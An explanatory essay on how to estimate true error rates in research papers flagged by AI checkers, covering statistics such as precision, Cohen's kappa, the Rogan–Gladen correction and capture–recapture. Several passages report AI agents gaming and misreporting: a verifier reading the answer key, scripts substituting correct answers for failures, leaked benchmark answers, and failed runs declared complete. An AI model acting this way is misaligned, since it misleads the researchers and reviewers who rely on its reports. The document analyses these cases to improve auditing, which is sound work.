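In November 2026, the entrepreneur Casey Handmer set off a dispute about astrophysics papers by publishing flagged errors before experts had checked them. He announced on X that his project had found nearly 1,000 major errors in published papers, most of them still uncorrected. The project's website listed 872, which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had identified. Handmer wrote that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and checked thousands more in greater depth.

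The computer scientist Greg Durrett (2026), who works with astronomers at the NSF-Simons Institute for Cosmic Origins, replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that the audit of 50,000 papers had been shallow. By the website's own description, the audit screened 50,269 papers for the language of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), leftover chatbot phrases, shared text, retractions and forgotten notes such as "TODO". It found very little wrong. The 872 flags came from a much smaller group, the 200 most-cited papers and 459 that the project added in a later pass.

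The difference affects any error rate that readers calculate from the announcement. Dividing 872 by 50,269 gives 1.7 flagged major errors per 100 papers. Dividing it by the 659 papers that the model examined in depth gives 132 per 100, or more than one per paper on average. Neither figure is an error rate for astrophysics, because nobody had confirmed the flags and the most-cited papers aren't typical of the field.

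Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few flags on papers he knew. The first was on a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about the mass-metallicity relation, the tendency of heavier galaxies to contain a larger share of elements heavier than helium. Astronomers estimate that share from a galaxy's light, using formulas called calibrations that can give different results for the same galaxy. According to the flag, the paper's simulations matched observations of how the relation changes over time only because the comparison mixed calibrations.

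Torrey thought the claim that the simulations matched the observations was perhaps generous, but he didn't consider it an error because the paper had evidence for it. He also objected to the website's correction, which wasn't a complete sentence and put too much weight on one calibration. Astronomers generally avoid relying on a single calibration because of the known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he co-wrote one of the studies that the website listed as criticising the claim. It is normal in science for a later paper to disagree with an earlier one, and a model that treats every such disagreement as an error will report many errors in famous papers, because other scientists discuss those papers most.

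Durrett concluded that many of the 872 flagged errors were the AI's own mistakes, and that experts could spot them quickly. He supported using AI to correct the literature, but complained that people had spent their time here fixing the AI's mistakes. His examples justify distrust of the headline number, but they don't provide a better one, because Torrey looked at only a few flags and chose papers he was familiar with.

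Checking a random sample of the flags would be enough to estimate how many are real errors. If specialists examined 50 of the 872 flags, chosen at random, and confirmed 30, the estimated precision would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%, or about 400 to 640 real errors. If two specialists each spent two hours on every flag, the sample would take 200 hours and the full list almost 3,500. Bianchi and colleagues took this approach to their GPT-5 checker, with human reviewers examining only some of the mistakes it flagged.

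### Referees that read only the text

Another way to test a checker is to run it on a paper before and after the authors fix the problem it flagged. If it raises the same objection both times, that objection is weak evidence that the paper is wrong.

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of the papers. In an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), these referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

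The referees flagged 11 of the 16 broken drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected ones, a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 38%. If one draft in ten had such a flaw, the precision of their flags would be 11%, barely better than the 10% expected from picking drafts at random. With so few drafts, these percentages are very uncertain, but the two counts are so close that the flags can't have been much use for telling broken drafts from corrected ones.

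The referees objected to the corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, itself an agent, said the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The weakness was real, but the flags were false because the papers described it accurately. Counting such flags as errors would penalise the most candid authors.

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) presents an AI review system whose reviewers can't list as a weakness any limitation that a paper already acknowledges in its sections on limitations or future work. This rule should remove many false flags, but it can also exclude real errors. If an abstract reports a number as an average over five runs and the limitations section admits that it comes from the best run, the abstract is still wrong. Checkers should therefore ask whether a paper's main claims are consistent with the limitations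 it discloses.

The editor did much better when it read the code. It examined three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Removing the leak lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

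A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning each into a script and running it on the data that the authors had deposited. Maier reports these results:

| Referee's grade | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |
| All | 276 | 101 (37%) |

About half of the major criticisms did not overturn the paper's main conclusion. Some of these may still have been correct, but they didn't show a major error in that conclusion. Major criticisms were more than twice as likely as minor ones to overturn a conclusion, so the referees' grades were somewhat informative. But of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion, the referees had graded 24 as minor, and an audit that followed up only major criticisms would have missed them.

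Most of these experiments trained or probed fairly small language models, so agents could rerun them with little compute. Checking a clinical trial this way would be much slower or more expensive. A script can also be wrong, for example if it tests a different hypothesis from the one in the criticism, so someone should read any script that overturns a conclusion before counting it as proof.

### Biases of AI judges

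Researchers often use a second language model to decide which flagged errors are real. This saves experts time, but the model's verdict can depend on factors unrelated to whether the paper is wrong.

When a language model judges whether a flagged error is real, its verdict may depend on who wrote the text. Research from 2024, cited in *Beyond fabrication*, found that language models can recognise their own output and prefer it to other text. This problem can now arise with research papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference at which AI agents were both the primary authors and the reviewers. Models from the same family can also share blind spots, as Maier notes of the agents in the Society study. A 2026 paper by Song, also cited in *Beyond fabrication*, found that a different model can catch errors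 that a reviewer using the author's own model misses, though the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

Presentation can also affect a model's judgments. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that model judges' preferences between two answers changed with the order of the answers. In the Society study, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple check using text with scrambled words. A judge that can't reliably distinguish an argument from a jumble of the same words is probably responding to vocabulary and style. This could favour AI-written papers, whose prose is usually fluent, or hurt them if they disclose more limitations than human papers do.

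Finally, some judges are lenient. *Beyond fabrication* compared a rule-based program with a language model at tracing the numbers in AI-written papers to their sources. Given the same evidence, the language model correctly traced more numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. In a separate test on 30 papers, one AI judge passed twice as many as another. The number of papers that fail an audit can therefore depend heavily on which model the auditors choose.

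Auditors will overcount errors if they treat everything a strict checker can't verify as false. The rule-based program in *Beyond fabrication* certified only about a quarter of the numbers. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, but they could also trace most of the numbers it had left uncertified (72% in one sample and 57% in another), so counting every uncertified number as an error would have been wrong more often than right.

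How this affects a comparison depends on whether the judge treats AI-written and human papers alike. Suppose 4% of the AI-written papers and 2% of the human ones have a major error.

| How the judge performs | AI-written papers flagged | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| As above, but 98% specificity on AI-written papers | 5.1% | 6.5% |
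| As in the second row, but 40% sensitivity on AI-written papers | 6.4% | 6.5% |

In the second row, the judge is unbiased, but false flags make a twofold difference look small. In the third, the judge's specificity is three points higher for AI-written papers, which makes the human papers look worse. In the last row, the judge misses more errors in AI-written papers, so the two groups look almost the same. A single accuracy figure for the judge doesn't reveal any of these distortions, so a study should measure sensitivity and specificity separately for AI-written and human papers. Using judges from several model families also helps, as long as the study reports how often they disagree.

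*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, concludes that its automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own. The study added a peer review in which reviewers had both each paper and the artifacts behind it. Even this review needs people to decide the cases that the artifacts don't settle.

### How to settle a flag

The first step should be to state exactly which sentence, number or proof step is alleged to be wrong, why, and what the correct version would be. If nobody can write down a correct version, as with the unreadable correction that Torrey criticised, the flag may be only a vague objection. Whoever prepares the flags should also merge duplicates, since one wrong number repeated in an abstract, a table and a conclusion could otherwise count as three errors.

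The researchers should fix the severity scale before they see any flags. Otherwise they might unintentionally set the threshold for a major error where it favours one side. They also need to apply the scale strictly, because an error that is impressive to find may have only modest consequences. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a manuscript with a counterexample to a lemma, or auxiliary result, in one of his papers. He suspected the sender had used AI. The flag was correct, but the main theorem of that part of the paper didn't need the lemma. The sender had missed a more basic problem, an incorrect description of a key definition on which all the later results relied. The mathematician believed he could fix it with some fiddly work. An audit that counted the lemma as a major error and stopped there would have reported one major error for the wrong reason.

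Two experts in the field should then judge each flag without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the paper. Because the writing style may reveal this even when the authors' names are removed, the experts could see only the flagged passage, the evidence needed to assess it and the proposed correction, all in a standard format. Asking them afterwards to guess who wrote each paper would show whether the blinding worked. Hiding whether the flag came from a person or a model would also help, since an expert who distrusts AI might dismiss its flags too quickly.

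The experts should work independently at first, because one might otherwise defer to the other. *Discuss More, Comment Less* similarly has its AI reviewers write their comments separately before discussing them, to reduce conformity and premature consensus. After the first round, the researchers can calculate how often the experts agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because two experts who reject almost every flag will agree most of the time by chance.

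Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of flags on which the experts agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "real", then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts judge 100 flags and each calls 50 of them real. If they agree on 80 flags, kappa is 0.60, because chance alone would give 50% agreement. Now suppose each expert calls only 7 flags real, and only 2 flags are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100 flags, but very little about which ones are real. Chance alone would give 87% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23.

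In *Beyond fabrication*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on 48 numerical claims. They judged whether each number came from the right place in an agent's files, which is a fairly concrete question. Agreement is likely to be lower on whether a conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. A low kappa often means that the definition of an error is unclear, in which case the researchers should revise it and have the experts judge a new batch. A high kappa doesn't prove that the experts are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake. When two experts disagree, a third can decide, but the study should still report the kappa from before any discussion.

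When a paper's code and data are available, someone should use them to check the flag. The fourth flag on Handmer's list alleged that a method for simulating supernovae doesn't conserve momentum exactly, although the paper claims it does. Someone with the code could test this by adding up the momentum before and after an explosion. But running the code won't settle every flag. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which studies AI agents that analyse the same data in many different ways, recommends first checking that a paper's headline estimates can be reproduced. Referees would then see the few analytical choices that change the conclusion, and decide with the authors which alternatives are appropriate. If an alternative analysis gives a different result but both choices were defensible, the original isn't an error.

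The authors should have a chance to reply, because they may know that a symbol has an unusual meaning or that a missing step appears in an earlier paper. Their agreement is also strong evidence that the error is real. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which presents a tool for testing research claims, AI agents recalculated results and found two errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. No human reviewed the study's other findings.

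Silence from a paper's authors or journal is weak evidence about whether a flagged error is real. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?*, writes that he has posted around a hundred comments about papers on PubPeer and that fewer than 10% have led to any action by editors. Many of the papers had very serious problems, similar to those in studies that journals had retracted. An audit that accepted only published corrections as confirmation would reject most of these flags, whether or not they were right.

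Replies also create an imbalance between the two groups, because an AI-written paper may have nobody to defend it, so some false flags against it might survive. A study could appoint a specialist to defend each AI-written paper using the agent's code and logs. It should also report the results before and after the replies, to show how much the replies changed the results for each group.

Experts won't be able to settle some flags, because the data are private or the experts disagree. The study should report these flags as unresolved instead of dropping them. If experts confirm 40 of 100 flags, reject 35 and can't settle 25, the precision is between 40% and 65%. Dropping the unresolved flags would give 53%, which is right only if they are real as often as the settled ones. That may not be true if unresolved flags are more common in human papers, whose authors seldom release everything an expert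 would need to decide.

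## Estimating the errors that no one has found

An audit counts only the errors that some checker noticed, even after experts have ruled on every suspected error. The number of known errors in a group of papers depends on how many errors the papers contain and how hard people have looked for them, so a low count can mean that the papers were written carefully or that few people read them.

A paper's age alone can greatly affect how many of its errors are known. If readers find 10% of a paper's remaining errors each year, they will have found 41% of them after five years but only 2.6% after three months. Human papers that are five years old would then have about sixteen times as many known errors as equally flawed AI-written papers that are three months old. For the same reason, a fall in the errors found in recent arXiv papers may be partly because people have had less time to find them.

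Differences in readership could leave more errors unnoticed in either AI-written or human papers. When a company announces that its model has proved a famous conjecture, specialists have good reason to look for a gap, but hardly anyone may read a manuscript released alongside hundreds of others. Most human papers also have few readers, though some of those readers are students and rivals who build on the results and notice when something doesn't work. Authors who expect a mistake to embarrass them also check their own work, and a person who submits fifty quickly generated drafts has less reason to check each one.

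The amount of checking also changes over time. King and Worthington note that the AAAI-26 conference on AI added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Comparing known errors in those papers with known errors in earlier ones would partly measure the change in checking. Researchers should therefore run the same search for errors on AI-written and human papers. The search may still find errors more easily in one group, which they have to correct for.

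### Correcting the flagged rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here the test is the checker, and the disease is a major error.

The share of all papers that a checker flags is the denominator of the formula for precision. With *r* again as the true share of papers with a major error, *s* as the sensitivity and *c* as the specificity, it is

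*f* = *sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*).

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms with *r* gives *f* + *c* − 1 = *r*(*s* + *c* − 1), and therefore

*r* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a checker flags 30% of human papers and 20% of AI-written ones. Its specificity is 95% on both, but its sensitivity is 80% on human papers and only 50% on AI-written ones. The true error rate is 33% for both groups (0.25/0.75 for the human papers and 0.15/0.45 for the AI-written ones). The AI-written papers seemed a third less likely to be wrong only because the checker missed more of their errors.

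| Papers | Flagged | Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30% | 80% | 33% |
| AI-written | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| AI-written | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| AI-written | 20% | 40% | 43% |

At a sensitivity of 40%, the order reverses and the AI-written papers are worse. So the comparison depends on the sensitivity, which most audits don't report. If experts have already rejected the false flags, *c* is effectively 1 and the true rate is simply the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity.

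Researchers also need to know the sensitivity quite precisely. If they estimated the 50% from 100 test errors, its 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 60%, which covers all three AI rows in the table. With 400 test errors, the interval would narrow to 45% to 55%, and the true rate would lie between 30% and 38%. That range does not include the uncertainty from chance in which papers the audit sampled.

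Some checkers are too weak for any correction to work. The text-only referees in the Society study had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 38%, so *s* + *c* − 1 is about 0.06. The correction divides by this number, so a difference of one percentage point in the flagged rate would become a difference of 16 points in the estimate. If the checker flags a smaller share of papers than its false-positive rate (1 − *c*), the formula gives a negative error rate, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong for these papers.

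The estimate should also use a checker's sensitivity for papers, which is the share of flawed papers it flags. Most tests instead measure the share of individual errors it finds. A checker that has a 50% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, flags half of the papers with one error but 88% of those with three.

Low sensitivity also affects people who use a checker as a filter and trust whatever it leaves unflagged. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to choose which answers from a language model people should review, gives a formula for the errors that remain. In the notation above, the share of unflagged papers that are wrong is

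*r*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

In the example where both groups have a true error rate of 33%, this comes to 9.5% for the human papers and 21% for the AI-written ones. A reader who relied on the checker would accept wrong papers more than twice as often from the AI-written group as from the human group.

### Planted errors

To measure sensitivity, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. One way to get them is to have a person or a program plant small errors in a real paper, then count how many the checker reports. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 planted errors of several kinds. One made the abstract report a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results reported 2.25. Another added a *p*-value of 0.08, which isn't significant by the usual standard, to the words "significantly outperforms the baseline".

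*Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a much larger test, with 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The researchers made three altered copies of each paper, and a copy normally had one error each in its citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. The errors came in three grades. For instance, a subtle mathematical error was a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one was an equation whose units made no sense. Three language models judged whether each review had mentioned each planted error.

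The twelve AI reviewers found very different shares of the errors. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Replacing that sentence with 978 lines of instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

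The highest totals came from GPT-5.5 with the long instructions and from SKEPTHICAL, a reviewer that the researchers built. It combines several models, runs code to check numbers and retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites.

| Errors found | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
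| Machine learning, SKEPTHICAL | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |

GPT-5.5 found 18% of the wrong citations in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. The researchers suggest the models know the machine-learning literature better, so they can notice a misreported finding without opening the cited paper. A sensitivity measured in one field may therefore not apply to another. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false flags.

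In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first batch was too easy for the models, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93.

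The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the preregistration (a plan that researchers publish before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A careful referee would ask about that. A missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one because it leaves no contradiction on the page.

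Litvak didn't measure how often the systems flagged errors that weren't there, so his ranking favors systems that raise many objections. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52. Some of the other comments probably concern real flaws that were already in the papers, but nobody checked them. He also verified only a sample of the planted errors by hand. His best result is still close to one he cites from a research group at the University of Chicago, whose best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight arXiv subject areas.

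Researchers can use these results to correct for each type of error separately. Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors found by the share that checkers usually catch, so if they catch 10% of one type, each one found counts as ten. For example, if an audit finds 50 wrong numbers and 20 wrong citations, and checkers usually catch 91% of wrong numbers but only 27% of wrong citations, the estimated totals are 55 wrong numbers and 74 wrong citations. Wrong citations are therefore estimated to be more common, even though the audit found fewer of them. Litvak points out that the method fails for errors that no system can catch, because the audit finds none of them and any multiple of zero is zero.

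A checker's overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors, so it can differ between AI-written and human papers even if the checker is equally good at finding each type of error in both. For example, a checker that finds 90% of wrong numbers and 25% of wrong citations would find about 71% of all errors if 70% of them were wrong numbers and the rest were wrong citations. It would find about 45% if those proportions were reversed.

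### Human referees

In October 2026, news sites reported that language models had far outperformed human referees at spotting methodological errors in clinical studies. The reports are based on a preprint on medRxiv, a server for medical papers, from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team tested 15 models on two sets of papers, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). The first set came from an older experiment with 607 human reviewers. Because the models might have memorised that material, the team added a second set of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error.

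Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reports that in 2008, human reviewers found about 27% of the deliberate errors in three papers about clinical trials. The reviewers didn't know that the errors were deliberate. On the same papers, AI models found between 53% and 96%. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% on the newer trials, so memorisation can't explain much of its success.

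Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged whether each review had found each error. Anthropic made both of them and the top-scoring model. The judges didn't know who had written each review and used a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general judgment of quality would. A larger problem is that Гоменюк doesn't report how often reviews flagged errors that weren't there. A reviewer that listed every possible worry about a clinical trial would also score well against an answer key.

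Older experiments support the low human figure. Gusev and Bernal Neira review experiments in which 221 referees found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 203 others found about a third of ten. Training the referees helped little. Referees also vary widely. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that when researchers planted nine significant errors in manuscripts about clinical trials, referees found three on average, but nearly a quarter found one or none.

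These figures probably understate what peer review can catch. Journals usually ask more than one referee, and if three referees each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find 61%. A referee who has found two fatal flaws may also not bother to list seven more, because two are enough to reject the paper. Even so, auditors who counted only the errors that a single referee reported would need to multiply their total by almost four to estimate the true number.

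### Real errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A planted error usually contradicts some other part of the paper, because the person or program that planted it changed only one sentence. An author who misunderstands something tends to write the same wrong thing throughout, so the paper stays consistent. If a checker finds a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones, the corrected error rate will be too low.

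The alternative is to test checkers on papers with known real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* did this in 2025 with SPOT, a set of 91 published errors collected from withdrawal notices on arXiv and comments on PubPeer. The set includes only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could confirm without outside data or code. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched one of them.

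The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision, because the researchers treated their list of errors as complete and counted every other flag as false. Based on case studies with experts, they thought it unlikely that many of these flags were real errors. Both numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because every model in the SPOT test has several successors, and newer models did far better in the planted-error studies of 2026. But those studies used different papers and easier errors, so the rise from 21% to over 70% doesn't measure progress.

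*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes a 2024 test by Liu and Shah in which models found the error that the researchers had planted in 7 of 13 computer science papers. That rate of 54% is more than twice o3's rate on SPOT a year later. The two tests used papers that differed in field and length, and 13 is a small sample, but the gap is again in the direction one would expect if real errors are harder to find than planted ones.

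Sets of real errors are also biased, because they include only errors that someone noticed, and unnoticed errors may be harder for a model to find too. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, for example, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models on papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv. Real errors give a better estimate of a model's sensitivity than planted ones do, but that estimate could still be too high.

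### Why errors in AI-written papers may be harder to find

The sensitivities of 80% and 50% in the example above are invented. The studies that planted errors used ordinary psychology papers, preprints and clinical trials, not papers by research agents, so they don't show whether checkers miss more errors in AI-written work. There are several reasons to think checkers might.

Research agents often check their own drafts before releasing them, so the errors that remain are the ones the check missed. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, 60 of which a language model can detect. Each pass finds 80% of the detectable errors, so the agent finds and fixes 48, leaving 12 detectable errors and 40 undetectable ones. If an auditor then runs a similar model on the released papers, it will find about 10 of the remaining 52. Its sensitivity has fallen from 48% to 18%, although neither the model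 nor the type of error has changed.

Human papers go through the same kind of selection, but people do the checking. The errors that remain are those that people tend to miss, and a model may find some of these easily. An AI checker would therefore have an advantage on human papers, and a human expert might have one on AI-written papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study that fits this pattern. Human reviewers in that study found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had already passed an automated review.

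Another reason is that agents can describe failed work as though it had succeeded. Gusev and Bernal Neira report on a test with 97 scientific workflows. Researchers examined the failed runs of ten models working in Claude Code, and three quarters of those runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A person who knows that an experiment failed can lie about it, but is less likely to write a confident results section by mistake. If the text contains no sign of the failure, a checker that reads only the text has little chance of finding it. The same is true of a misattributed number.

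However, some errors in AI-written papers should be easier to find. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and agents leave code and logs that human authors rarely share. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated checkers with access to execution logs found nearly all the failures that researchers had planted in the runs, but fewer mismatches between the paper and the code.

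The direct way to compare how well a checker catches errors in AI-written and human papers is to plant the same errors in both and run the checker on them. The result may depend on who plants the errors, because a model might be unusually good or bad at spotting errors that a related model invented. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to plant errors in peer-reviewed papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones. A study should use several models, or people, to plant the errors.

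### Capture–recapture

Researchers can estimate the number of undetected errors, without planting any, by comparing what two checkers find. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used the method since a study by Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

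If checker A finds 40 errors in a set of papers, checker B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then B found half of the errors that A found. If B also found half of all the errors, there must be 60 in total. The two checkers have found 50 different errors between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unseen. In general, if A finds *a* errors, B finds *b* and both find *m*, the estimated total is

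*N* = *ab* / *m*.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula. When the numbers are small, researchers often use Chapman's version, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which reduces the bias and still gives an estimate when the lists have no errors in common. In this example it gives 59.5.

Auditors can use this method only if they record who found each error, and many audits lose that record by merging their checkers' lists. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for cases where nobody knows which defects both inspectors found, but explains that the estimates should be more precise when this is known.

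False flags make the estimate too high. Two checkers rarely invent the same error, so false flags usually lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem when a laboratory mistake creates a "ghost" animal that nobody finds again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of one over the precision of the other list. If 60 errors exist and only 30 of the other checker's 40 flags are real, the formula gives 80. The auditors should determine which flags are real before they calculate the estimate.

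The checkers also have to work independently. Gans (2026) points out in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that human reviewers may change what they investigate if they know in advance what an AI report will cover. If they leave the calculations to the AI and concentrate on the study's design, the two lists will have few errors in common. An overlap of 10 instead of 20 would double the estimate to 120 errors for the same papers.

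### Shared blind spots

When checkers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose that the papers in the example have 100 errors, but neither A nor B can see 40 of them. Of the other 60, A finds 40 and B finds 30, independently of each other, and 20 are on both lists. These counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60. The auditors conclude that 10 errors remain when the true number is 50, and they cannot detect the mistake from the two lists alone.

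This can happen even when checkers have some chance of finding every error. Suppose there are 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each of two checkers finds 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and 34 of these are found by both. The estimate is therefore 74 errors instead of 100. The two lists together contain 66 errors, so the auditors would expect to have missed 8, when they have missed 34.

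Language models often make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes, because the judges were so often wrong about the same things. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the usual formula for effective sample size would put that correlation at about 0.44. They also cite research which found that models trained on similar data share errors, so adding reviewers of the same kind contributes little.

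Litvak describes his systems as only partly correlated in what they find, and combining them raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. But if the eleven systems on his leaderboard worked independently and all errors were equally hard to find, the chance that all eleven would miss a particular error would be about 1 in 6,500, given how many each found alone. They should then have found all 100 errors, but they missed seven.

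Litvak knew the true number of errors, so his results also show how capture–recapture would have performed. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and Refine.ink, the other commercial tool, found 57. All the systems combined found only 93, so the models must also have found at least 55 of Refine.ink's 57. If the models are checker A and Refine.ink is checker B, the estimated total is between 91 and 94. Auditors using this estimate would have expected at most one or two more errors, but seven to nine remained.

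Two runs of the same model shouldn't be counted as two separate checkers. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, the extra runs found no further errors. In the SPOT study, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If the runs had been independent and the errors equally hard to find, four runs would have found 56%. The extra runs therefore helped somewhat, but some errors were much harder for o3 to find than others, and rerunning the same model is an inefficient way to find those.

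It's better to choose checkers that work in different ways, such as a specialist who reads the paper and a program that reruns the code, because they are less likely to miss the same errors. Both may still miss an experiment that the authors never mention. If auditors have removed the false flags and the checkers didn't divide the work between them, the auditors should treat a capture–recapture estimate as a minimum unless there is good evidence that the checkers are independent.

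Planted errors can help measure how often the checkers miss the same errors. If auditors plant 100 errors before the search, and A finds 60 of them and B finds 50, independent checkers should have about 30 in common. If they have 40 in common, that is a third more than expected, so the estimate for the real errors should also rise by a third, from 60 to 80. The auditors can do this separately for AI-written and human papers, since the same two checkers might be nearly independent on one and miss the same errors on the other. The planted errors need to include deleted information as well as wrong statements, or the correction will leave out the kind of error that every system in Litvak's test missed.

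## How often published human research is wrong

Most measurements of error in human papers cover one field and one kind of mistake, usually one that a program can easily find. The rates run from 0.2% of papers to 99%, largely because the studies counted such different things.

### Numbers that contradict each other

The largest measurement concerns *p*-values in psychology. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05. They report it with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that reflects the sample size. Those two numbers determine the *p*-value, so a reader can recompute it without the data. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015)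 used a free program called statcheck to recompute *p*-values in 30,717 articles from eight journals.

The program converts an article to plain text and searches it for results in American Psychological Association format. It then recomputes each *p*-value and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch is called an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if only one of the two values is significant.

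Suppose an article reports *F*(2, 56) = 1.203, *p* < .001. The correct *p*-value for that statistic is about 0.31, so statcheck marks a gross inconsistency. The *p*-value may be right and the *F* a misplaced decimal point for 12.03, but the program can't identify which number is wrong. It does allow for rounding. For *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05, the recomputed *p*-value is .055, but the unrounded *t* could be as high as 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

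Of the 16,695 articles in which the program could read any results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Of the individual *p*-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Journals ranked differently by article than by *p*-value. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%) but one of the lowest rates per *p*-value (9.0%), because its articles contained so many tests. *PLoS* had the highest rate per *p*-value, 14.0%.

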